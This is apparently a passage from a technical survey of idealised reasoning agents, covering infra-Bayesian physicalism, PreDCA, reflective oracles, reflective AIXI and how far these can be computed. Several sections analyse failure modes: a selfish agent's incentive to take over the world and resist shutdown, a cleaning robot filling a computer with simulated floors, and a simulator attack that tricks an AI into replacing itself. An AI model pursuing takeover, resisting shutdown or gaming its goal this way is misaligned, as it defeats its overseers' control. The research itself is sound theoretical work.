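A physicalist agent knows its own source code, $G$. The computation $G(h)$ determines its next action after the history $h$. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that $G$ would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, and then that $G$ would respond by raising its right hand. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world is running $G$ with a red room as input, and in the theory this is what it means for the agent to see a red room.

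If the world in a hypothesis never runs $G$ on a red room, the agent's plan for red rooms makes no difference there, so that hypothesis has no influence on the plan. This lets the agent favour theories that explain its existence, such as a theory of how someone came to build it. AIXI can't do this because it takes its own existence for granted.

To evaluate a policy, the agent assumes that $G$ follows it and calculates the worst-case loss. But someone might run $G$ with false memories. If the agent assumed that $G$ followed the policy in those runs too, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy only to histories in which the world also ran $G$ at every earlier step and the agent's computer gave correct results. They call this definition tentative.

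The agent's body and computer are now part of the world, so the agent can represent an anvil destroying them. After the anvil lands, the world runs $G$ on no further input. The agent can also represent the heat its computer gives off, which matters if a trading partner deals only with computers that run cool. But it compares policies by what $G$ outputs, not by how $G$ calculates those outputs. It can make its computer run cooler only if some output has that effect, such as a command to switch to a slower processor.

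### Copied and deleted observers

For a physicalist agent, the world either runs $G$ on a given history or doesn't, and the number of copies has no meaning. Kosoy defended this to Filan with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of a program, and they still seem to if we move them into one room. It is less clear how many copies are running if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires. There is no obvious point in this series at which two copies become one.

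Kosoy has also analyzed copying within ordinary infra-Bayesianism, where the number of copies does matter. Suppose robots toss fair coins, and each robot that sees heads then makes one copy of itself. Two-thirds of the robots will remember heads. If the robots that see tails make the copies instead, only one-third will. The right probability of heads for an average robot therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss, and no ordinary hypothesis about the toss can represent that dependence.

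Kosoy's solution resembles the treatment of Newcomb's problem. Murphy picks a time, predicts the robots' policy up to then and simulates the population. Murphy then draws a random robot that exists at that time, and the agent lives through that robot's history. If the agent departs from the predicted policy, it receives the maximum reward. An agent that learns this law does well on average across the population at any late time, and the method also works when robots are weighted unequally. Kosoy expects the guaranteed average to equal the best achievable one but hasn't proved it.

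### Goals about computations

A physicalist agent's loss, $L(y,\alpha)$, depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, so the agent can care about things it never observes. For example, if a stranger's suffering is a computation, the agent can care whether the world runs it.

This offers a way to define a goal about floors, which AIXI's formula can't do. A designer could write a program that simulates rooms and floors, and base a cleaning robot's loss on which simulated histories the world is running. The bridge transform can detect when the real floors go through the same steps as the simulation. The robot would gain nothing by rewiring its reward receiver. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for simple grid worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, but they leave theories of physics that involve chance open.

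Kosoy and Appel reject the simpler approach of translating physical states directly into things of value because the translation would be another bridge rule, with the same problems as the first.

Their approach also has a drawback because, as Kosoy told Filan, the theory doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Although the robot no longer forges its reward, it may fill a computer with simulated clean floors if that is easier than cleaning a real one.

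The theory also allows selfish goals, such as having the world run $G$ on the input "you have received a large reward". Kosoy has pointed out that such an agent has an incentive to take over the world and then run its own program on whatever inputs it likes. Making an ordinary agent care less about later rewards might discourage such long-term plans, but it wouldn't discourage this agent, because a program that runs late in physical time counts as much as one that runs early.

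### The monotonicity principle

The most controversial feature of the theory is the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make things worse:

$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\;\Longrightarrow\;L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha').$$

A smaller $\alpha$ leaves fewer outputs open, so the world is running more.

This principle follows from the worst-case rule. Suppose the program in the screen example is a suffering mind, and the agent assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the screen displays the output, the program is certainly running and the loss is 1. If the screen is blank, the program may still be running, so the worst-case loss is also 1. The agent has no reason to prefer the blank screen. Kosoy and Appel prove that we can replace any loss function with one that obeys the principle without changing the agent's worst-case loss.

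The bridge transform allows hidden computations because a more detailed description of the world might reveal them. For example, a screen that looks blank might hold a record in the arrangement of its atoms. Kosoy and Appel want added detail to narrow the agent's beliefs but never contradict them, so a coarse description can't rule out these computations.

The consequences are hard to accept. The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and creating another world that has no effect on this one can never be bad, however much suffering the new world contains. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Extra copies of the agent never do harm, and in the loss function that Kosoy and Appel construct for such an agent, only the best-off copy counts.

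Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible explanations, which they list roughly in order of plausibility:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be.
- Something is wrong with the theory.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to suffering may be betting on an afterlife.
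- The principle is correct, and we should accept it.

They also argue that an AI with this defect might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between total destruction and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. A more worrying case is an AI that must compromise between several users. It might build a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob.

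### Attempts to remove monotonicity

Kosoy and Appel noticed in 2021 that they could avoid monotonicity by keeping only the possibilities in which the world runs no more programs than $\Theta$ requires. They called this a cheap solution and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops a version of it, with mathematics by Kosoy. Its "conservative" bridge transform treats a program as not running unless $\Theta$ gives a reason it must be. If the screen is blank and the agent doesn't know the program's output, the program counts as not running, so the agent can now prefer a blank screen to one that records a suffering mind.

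The new version keeps a weaker requirement, that an agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the world runs the program. Oddly, if the screen is blank and the agent learns that the output is 0, the conservative transform switches from "certainly not running" to "certainly running", even though the agent's belief about the world has only become more precise. In the original version, the program might have been running all along, so more precise beliefs never add a possibility.

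Kosoy thinks the old principle still contains some truth about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone can guarantee about its performance. An agent that wants to avoid certain computations may also be unwilling to run the experiments it needs in order to learn.

Another of Kosoy's proposals privileges the user's viewpoint, so the AI's loss depends on the user's actions and observations. This loss need not be monotonic, but every hypothesis again needs a bridge rule, this time for the user.

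No version of the theory has a general bound on regret. Kosoy told Filan that simple results should be possible, for example if the agent can do an experiment to find out which world it is in without losing anything. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap.

### Measuring how well a program pursues a goal

Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence is the closest thing in the theory to a grade. It compares a program with policies drawn at random:

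$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[\,L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\text{pol}}(G^*)\,\bigr].$$

$G^*$ is the policy that the program $G$ follows, $\xi$ is a distribution over policies, and $L_{\text{pol}}$ is a policy's worst-case expected loss under the agent's prior over hypotheses. If one in 1,024 policies drawn from $\xi$ does at least as well as the program, $g$ is 10.

The Legg-Hutter measure scores a policy by the rewards it receives, whereas $g$ can be used with a goal about anything the theory can express. But $g$ depends on the choice of goal, prior and random policies. For example, if we moved half the weight of $\xi$ to policies that do nothing, every program that beats doing nothing would score up to one point higher without having improved.

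There is also no physicalist AIXI with a perfect score, because $g$ isn't defined for uncomputable agents and an infinite score isn't possible. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can reach any finite score by reading their own code and searching through all policies, but they haven't proved this for unlimited lifetimes.

Kosoy also uses $g$ in reverse, to infer a goal from a program's behaviour. A goal $U$ is more plausible if it is simple and the program pursues it well:

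$$P(U)\;\propto\;2^{-K(U)}\,2^{\,g_U(G)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of the goal's shortest description and $g_U(G)$ is the program's score on that goal. Suppose it takes 30 bits to describe the goal "keep the garden watered", and a gardener scores 50 on it. This goal gets a weight of $2^{20}$. A more elaborate goal that takes 45 bits and fits slightly better, with a score of 52, gets only $2^{7}$.

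One reader objected that the best explanation might always be "act exactly as this person acts". Suppose a description of a person's brain takes $b$ bits and $\xi$ is uniform over all sequences of $n$ yes-or-no decisions. Only one sequence in $2^n$ matches the person's, so this useless goal gets a weight of about $2^{n-b}$, which is enormous if $n$ is much larger than $b$. If $\xi$ instead favoured simple policies, as Kosoy and Appel suggest, a policy drawn from $\xi$ would match the person's with a probability of at least about $2^{-b}$, and the goal's weight would be at most about 1.

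In a proposal called PreDCA, Kosoy applies this method to an AI that works out what its users want. The AI looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have acted so that the world never ran the AI's program. It then picks out the humans among them, infers their goals and acts on a combination of those goals. It gains nothing by changing people's goals later, because it uses the goals they had before it could influence them. But Kosoy has no concrete plan for telling humans from other precursors. Once the AI is confident about its users' goals, it also defers to them only as far as those goals require.

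### Simulated worlds and manipulated priors

Bridge rules may also make an agent vulnerable to manipulation by beings that exist only in its hypotheses. In this argument, which Kosoy credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, beings in another universe want to influence ours and expect us to build a powerful AI. They simulate everything the AI will see and store the results somewhere easy to describe in terms of their own physics. The AI can then explain its percepts either by our laws of physics with a long bridge rule or by the beings' laws with a short one.

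If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, it starts with $2^{100}$ times as much weight. The AI becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation, and no evidence corrects this while the simulation matches our world. The beings then make a false prediction at a moment of their choice, for example that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. The AI has already replaced itself by the time the prediction fails.

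Physicalist hypotheses don't contain bridge rules, so the simulation loses this advantage, though it may still have a smaller one. If the beings' laws of physics were 10 bits shorter than ours, the simulation would start with about a thousand times the weight of the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks remain possible and hope that an agent could defend itself by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree.

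PreDCA adds another defence, in which the AI would reject any hypothesis where it finds simulators among its precursors. Simulators count as precursors because they could have chosen not to run the simulation. This defence again depends on a reliable way to classify precursors, which nobody has.

Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents who share a world and can see the same evidence will form similar beliefs, because they don't treat their own viewpoints as special. An AI would then believe that it was in a simulation only if its user had reason to believe so too. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it may hold only if the AI and the user have similar goals from the start. It might also not apply to a simulation that modelled the user only roughly.

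It is also unclear whether an agent has to start out as a physicalist to get these benefits. AIXI can't define a physicalist hypothesis about itself, since no finite program computes what it does. But Kosoy told Filan that an ordinary agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of its own code, and so discover physicalism by itself.

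## Can AIXI be repaired with reflective oracles?

AIXI cannot hold true beliefs about worlds that contain agents like itself, and reflective oracles fix this. They also let an agent predict its own actions, which removes part of AIXI's dualism. But the repaired agents still need unlimited computation, a bad prior can still make them act foolishly, and they can still fall into traps.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

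Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may toss coins and query the same oracle.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be false, because always answering yes would make the program always output 0, and always answering no would make it always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. There is no contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the number in the question. If the program asked about 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

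Write $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0\mid x)$ for the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0. An oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there is a number $q$ with

$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda_T(0\mid x),$$

such that the oracle always answers yes when $p<q$ and always answers no when $p>q$.

The definition allows a range for $q$ because some programs never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, $q$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. In effect, the oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs. Other programs can find $q$ by querying the oracle with different values of $p$. Each query halves the range, so 20 queries locate $q$ to within about one in a million.

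Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. No program can compute one, but some are limit-computable, as are the limiting prices of a logical inductor.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI follows AIXI's rule, but its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows in detail why such an agent is itself a program with access to the oracle.

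AIXI falls outside its own hypothesis class because its predictions are ratios of two numbers that a program can approximate only from below. Wyeth and colleagues construct a predictor that divides by its own final probabilities, which it gets from the oracle instead of by running itself. It assigns every history a probability at least as large as the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' probabilities.

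The agent must also choose between actions that may be equally good, and no finite calculation can confirm that two numbers are exactly equal. The oracle makes this unnecessary. If the left lever has value $V_L$ and the right lever has value $V_R$, both between 0 and 1, we can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1+V_L-V_R).$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and pulls left if the answer is yes. If the left lever has a value of 0.6 and the right lever 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the agent pulls left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both levers are equally good.

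An environment that contains reflective AIXI is therefore one of reflective AIXI's own hypotheses, so the agent has a grain of truth. A program written to print the opposite of the agent's guess can no longer succeed every time, because it can determine the agent's probabilities but not which guess the agent will make if it guesses at random.

### Games between reflective agents

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a game that repeats forever. They proved that players who have a grain of truth about each other eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. But it was hard to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

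Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies has a best reply in the same set. However, the player's hypotheses don't include an opponent who forgives a defection and cooperates again.

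Wyeth and colleagues prove that the set of all strategies computable with a reflective oracle has the required property. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. Bayesian players with a suitable prior over it therefore satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. For example, suppose two such players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both care almost entirely about the current round, each eventually shows heads about half the time.

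This result is surprising because a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless two actions have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact to argue that such players generally can't learn to predict each other. If we add a small random real number to each reward, exact ties have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued rewards. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish are also not fully fixed, and they can be set so that the two actions have exactly equal values. The equilibrium therefore depends on these answers as well as on what the players learn.

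A second theorem covers players who know neither the rules of the game nor that other players exist. An ordinary Bayesian player may never explore enough in this setting, so the players use Thompson sampling: they draw an environment at random, act for a while as if it were the real one, and then draw again. In every computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1. But only the rewards still available count, so a player who has fallen into a trap and can no longer earn anything is still considered to be playing a best reply.

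All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose two agents win a prize only if they both go left or both go right. One reflective oracle can have them both go left and another can have them both go right, so agents with different oracles might never choose the same direction. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle as a model of people in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

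### Learning part of a pattern

The same construction improves Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it, depending on how the other bits are chosen. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor always learns such rules.

The theorem covers any computable rule that gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. The limits can depend on everything seen so far. On bits that the rule leaves open, they are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the reflective predictor's probability for a 1 at step $t$ to the range the rule allows, so $d_t=0$ if the prediction is inside the range. If a $k$-bit program computes the limits, then

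$$E\Bigl[\sum_{t}d_t^{\,2}\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(k+C),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The expectation is over the true process, which can be anything that obeys the rule, including one that no computer could simulate.

For a 100-bit rule, the total squared error is at most about 35, ignoring $C$. The expected number of predictions that miss the allowed range by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 3,500, however long the sequence is. Kusum's bound grows in proportion to the rule's length, like Solomonoff's bound for complete hypotheses. The known bounds for ordinary normalised prediction of selected bits grow much faster.

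The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself. Suppose the rule allows probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and the predictor gives 0.5. The corrected version moves this to 0.6, the nearest allowed value, and leaves predictions already in the range unchanged. We score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. If the true probability is 0.6, the correction improves the expected score by about 0.02, and by more if the true probability is higher. In general, the expected improvement is at least $2d_t^2$.

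But a program with access to the oracle can compute the corrected version, so the corrected version is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. This limits both the total improvement in score and the sum of the squared errors. This proof doesn't work for Solomonoff's original predictor, because no program can compute that predictor's probabilities accurately enough to correct them.

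Kosoy's forecaster learns incomplete models because someone puts them on its list, whereas the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind because it gives shorter programs more weight. Kosoy's theorem covers more general kinds of incomplete model, although Kusum also extends the bound to rules about any fixed number of future bits. Nobody knows whether the normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor can always learn incomplete models that make some bits random with exact probabilities and leave the rest arbitrary.

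Kusum also proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every infinite sequence. For example, suppose each prediction has a weight that is positive only when the predicted probability of a 1 is between 0.75 and 0.85, and that fades smoothly to zero at the ends of that range. If the weights have an infinite sum, the distance between the weighted proportion of 1s and the range tends to zero.

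This proof uses a rival predictor that bets on the errors. Let $p$ be the reflective predictor's probability for a 1 and $w$ the weight it gets. The rival multiplies the probability of the next bit $b$ by

$$1+y\,w\,(b-p),$$

where $y$ is a small stake. If 1s occur more often than predicted, the rival with a positive stake keeps gaining, and if they occur less often, the rival with a negative stake does. Each rival is again one of the predictor's hypotheses, so its total gain can't exceed some limit $A$. It follows that the weighted average error is at most $A/(yW)+y$, where $W$ is the total weight so far. If $A$ is 70 and $y$ is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.017 once the total weight reaches a million. Smaller stakes give smaller errors in the long run.

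Suppose an adversary always supplies the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor can then stay calibrated only if its probabilities approach 1/2, and the theorem implies that they do. A logical inductor can look badly calibrated for long stretches because it may have to assign probabilities to thousands of sentences before it learns whether any of them is true. The reflective predictor doesn't have this delay, because it sees each bit before it predicts the next one.

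### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans as if it will choose the best action in every future cycle. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Self-AIXI, which has one predictor for the environment and another for its own behaviour. It chooses only its current action and predicts what it will do afterwards.

Self-AIXI can still come to plan far ahead. At first, it picks the best next action given whatever it expects to do later. Once its self-model has learned that it chooses actions this way, its predictions of later rewards include one step of planning, and choosing the best action given those predictions adds another. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain conditions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses about itself. They gave no example where this condition holds, but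 Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to provide one.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the two predictors into one. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts the whole history of actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but uses the reflective predictor. Given the history $h$, it chooses the current action by

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;E\bigl[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\;\big|\;h,a\bigr],$$

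where $\gamma_i$ is the weight on the reward in cycle $i$. The expectation treats the current action as evidence and includes uncertainty about the agent's later actions.

This helps if something interferes with the agent's actions. Suppose a cleaning robot would earn 0.9 in a radioactive room if it acted as planned, but radiation makes it act at random there, so it earns only 0.2 on average. It could earn 0.5 elsewhere. As with the irradiated robot arm, AIXI has no reason to stay out if its history records what the robot actually did. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it acts at random there, so it expects 0.2 and stays out.

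Self-reflective AIXI doesn't correct every fault. If crossed wires always swap left and right, a robot that wants to go left keeps choosing left and going right. Wyeth considers this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action we want to happen, but a real robot would still go the wrong way. Wyeth and Hutter's variant, hardened AIXI, handles the swap by recalculating which commands it gave.

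An agent that doesn't assume control of its future actions may also distrust itself too much. In the "sink or swim" case, an agent on an island would like to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Suppose staying has a value of 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. After jumping in, the agent could swim or deliberately sink. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, but it can't represent the possibility that its later actions will differ from its plan.

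Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust solves this problem. In the claimed theorem, an agent in a deterministic world does nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain what the true environment is and that it will follow its own rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes.

The island shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, which is to stay. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so the value the agent assigns to jumping depends entirely on the other 1% of its beliefs. If those hypotheses predict that it will sink, jumping looks worthless and the agent stays, just as its main hypothesis predicted. Raising 99% to 99.9999% makes no difference. The agent that always takes the five-dollar bill makes a similar mistake. Wyeth suggests that specially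 chosen oracles might allow a repair but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that some choice of universal machine prevents agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, from converging to the policy that is best by their own beliefs. This happens even in a computable environment and with a grain of truth. They also proved that agents can avoid this failure by planning further and further ahead. But planning more steps means assuming control over more future actions, and that assumption fails in the radioactive room.

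### Agents that resemble each other

Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle. This predictor averages over programs that can query an oracle about the predictor's own probabilities. A typical query is whether the predictor, given the history $h$, assigns a probability greater than $p$ to the next bit being 1.

Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle doesn't assign the probability of programs that never finish to arbitrary outputs, which keeps the predictor closer to Solomonoff's. However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and before computing each bit, a program must set a limit on the questions it will ask. Agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead and estimate values approximately, though both the number of steps and the accuracy can increase over time.

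Agents that predict themselves and others together can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium for such agents. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best by its own beliefs, which treat its choices as evidence about the others, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play.

For example, suppose two identical agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent initially gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same prior. Let $m$ be the prior probability that a random strategy would have produced the moves so far. Since the two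 agents have always made the same moves, the probability that they are copies is now

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}.$$

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once this probability is above 1/2. If $\alpha=0.1$, the probability starts at 10%, so both agents defect. Once $m$ has fallen to 0.1, the probability is about 53%, so both agents start cooperating and continue to do so. But if 20% of the prior is on strategies that defect forever against a defector, $m$ never falls below 0.2 while the agents defect. The probability then stays below 36%, so they never cooperate.

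Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a large $\alpha$, because a world with two copies of one agent takes about half as many bits to describe as a world with two unrelated agents. They also prove that every Solomonoff prior creates some link between an agent's policy and its environment. The new equilibrium is still a weak standard. When agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes, as under a dogmatic prior, that any departure from its policy would be disastrous.

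### Space-time embedded intelligence

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and world completely in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). A designer places a program in the world, and from then on the world runs it and can change or delete it. Roughly, the best program of at most $l$ bits is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\ell(\pi)\le l}\;\sum_h\rho(h\mid\pi)\,u(h),$$

where $\rho(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability of the history $h$ if the world starts with program $\pi$ in it, and $u(h)$ is the value of that history. This definition takes account of hardware limits and of anvils, because a program that runs too slowly or gets destroyed leads to worse histories.

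Critics object that the definition assumes too little to guide anyone. Under it, the designer should choose the program that will probably turn out best, which nobody disputes. The definition puts everything difficult about an embedded agent, such as how its hardware works or how its decisions affect the world, into $\rho$. AIXI's separation of actions from percepts is unrealistic, but it gives the theory enough structure for proving bounds on prediction errors.

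### Computation, priors and traps

Reflective AIXI, like AIXI, has unlimited computation. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power, because such an agent would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

Like AIXI, reflective AIXI can get stuck in a foolish policy if its prior is bad enough, because its hypotheses include Leike and Hutter's dogmatic environments. A grain of truth means that the prior gives the true environment some weight, but the agent may never take the actions that would show which environment is the true one.

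The oracle is another arbitrary choice. Wyeth and colleagues note that, for any probability distribution over sequences, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. Anyone grading systems against reflective AIXI would therefore have to specify an oracle as well as a universal machine, and two graders with different oracles could disagree about what the ideal agent would do.

Finally, reflective oracles don't help with traps that the agent has no evidence about, such as a trap behind one of two identical doors. An oracle that answers questions about programs can't reveal which door is safe, because the agent doesn't know which program describes its world.

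## Can any of these ideals be computed or approximated?

Most of these ideals can be approximated only in a weak sense. Some algorithms make guesses that approach Solomonoff's predictions, a version of AIXI that allows a small margin of error, or reflective AIXI, but no algorithm can determine how close those guesses are. A logical inductor is computable, but the known algorithm is far too slow to use. So far, only a special case of infra-Bayesianism has an efficient algorithm with a guarantee that applies after a known number of rounds.

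### Four kinds of computability

Claims that an ideal "can be computed" may mean any of these:

- An algorithm finishes with the exact answer, as when it tests whether a number is prime.
- An algorithm can reach any accuracy we ask for. No computer can write out √2 in full, but it can find the first hundred digits and stop. The ideal is then computable with a known rate.
- An algorithm produces guesses that converge to the answer. The ideal is then limit-computable. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains, this is the same as having an anytime algorithm, which we can interrupt at any time for its latest guess.
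- An algorithm is efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time.

For example, suppose we want to know whether a program ever halts. We can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end. But if the guess is still "no" after a trillion steps, we may not know whether it will change.

| Ideal | Computable? | Known rate? | Efficient? |
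|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictions | In the limit | No | No |
| AIXI, exactly | Not even in the limit | No | No |
| AIXI, within a margin of error | In the limit | No | No |
| Reflective AIXI | In the limit | No | No |
| Logical inductor, prices on a given day | Yes | Exact | No |
| Logical inductor, limiting prices | In the limit | No | No |
| Learner for linear robust bandits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
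| Infra-Bayesian physicalist agent | No known algorithm | – | – |

A grader can't reliably measure how close a forecaster is to an ideal by comparing it with an algorithm that converges to that ideal at an unknown rate. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and, after a year of computation, an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor gives 31%. A program that is still running might print its next symbol tomorrow and move the approximation to 90%, so the one-point gap can't be used to estimate how far the forecaster is from the ideal.

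An algorithm can't supply the missing error margins either. If it could attach a correct margin to every guess, and the margins shrank to zero, a program could wait for a small enough margin and then print a bit to which Solomonoff's predictor gave a probability of at most 51%. It could do this for every bit, which Solomonoff's error bound rules out.

### Approaching Solomonoff's predictor

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes a simple way to approximate Solomonoff's prior $M$. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and gives each $n$-bit beginning of a program a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. It can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast, but every extra bit in the predictor's program doubles the delay. A 20-bit program that needs one second by itself takes about 12 days in this algorithm,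 and a 40-bit program takes about 35,000 years.

Getting close to $M$ itself can take much longer, because slow programs also contribute to it. The longest running time of any halting $k$-bit program is called a busy beaver number, and it grows faster than any computable function of $k$.

But the same fact makes $M$ hard to beat. Suppose we run another anytime algorithm $p$ for $t$ steps and then use its current predictions for a whole sequence $x$. If $L$ is the total loss in bits, Ebtekar and colleagues show that

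$$L_M(x)-L_{p,t}(x)\;\le\;\ell(t)+I(p:x)+O(1).$$

Here $\ell(t)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe $t$, and $I(p:x)$ is the information that the algorithm's code already contains about the data. Any $t$ up to $10^{18}$ takes only about 60 bits to write down, so $M$ is close to an upper limit for programs that could actually run, except those that contain a lot of information about the data.

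Like Solomonoff's prior, the mixture in Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026) is limit-computable. It averages only proper probability distributions, so its probabilities sum to one. Approximating it is difficult because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that compute such distributions.

Wyeth treats each program's output as a series of claims, such as "the probability of 01 is between 0.2 and 0.3", and checks them in stages. If the claims conflict or the program gets stuck, the algorithm keeps the claims it has already accepted and picks a distribution that fits them. A program that computes a distribution passes every check, so it enters the mixture unchanged. Like $M$, the mixture eventually predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, although $M$ does better on some sequences. Wyeth suggests that this weakens the case for treating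 $M$ as the one natural prior.

### AIXI with and without a margin of error

AIXI is harder to approximate than Solomonoff's predictor because it has to choose an action. Suppose two levers have equal value. An algorithm's estimates of the two values may converge but overtake each other forever, so its choice never settles. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable.

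The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by which of a series of increasingly powerful imaginary machines can solve them. The first is an ordinary computer. The second can also query an oracle for whether any ordinary program halts, and the functions it can compute are exactly the limit-computable ones. The third can query an oracle for whether programs for the second machine halt. According to Wyeth and Hutter, computing AIXI exactly may require this third machine.

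Allowing a margin of error solves the problem of ties. An algorithm can keep its current choice unless the other lever's estimated value is higher by more than 0.01. Since both estimates converge, they can't keep overtaking each other by that much, so the choice settles on a lever whose value is at most 0.01 below the best.

Leike and Hutter proved that, for any margin, there is a limit-computable agent with an unlimited lifetime whose expected reward stays within that margin of the best possible. Their *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent that explores enough to overcome a bad prior. But the margin applies only to the choice that the algorithm eventually settles on, and its current choice may be far worse.

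Earlier attempts to approximate AIXI restricted the programs it considers. AIXI*tl*, which Hutter described in 2000, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. It needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per cycle, and for $l=100$, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Joel Veness and colleagues, 2011) describes a practical program that uses models to predict from the most recent symbols of its history. The program plans by sampling possible futures, and it learned to play small games such as noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man. Running it for longer helps it use these limited models better, but doesn't make it consider all the programs that AIXI does.

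### Finding a reflective oracle

Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than exact AIXI, even though it can reason about agents as powerful as itself. It needs no margin of error, because the oracle breaks ties between equally good actions. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

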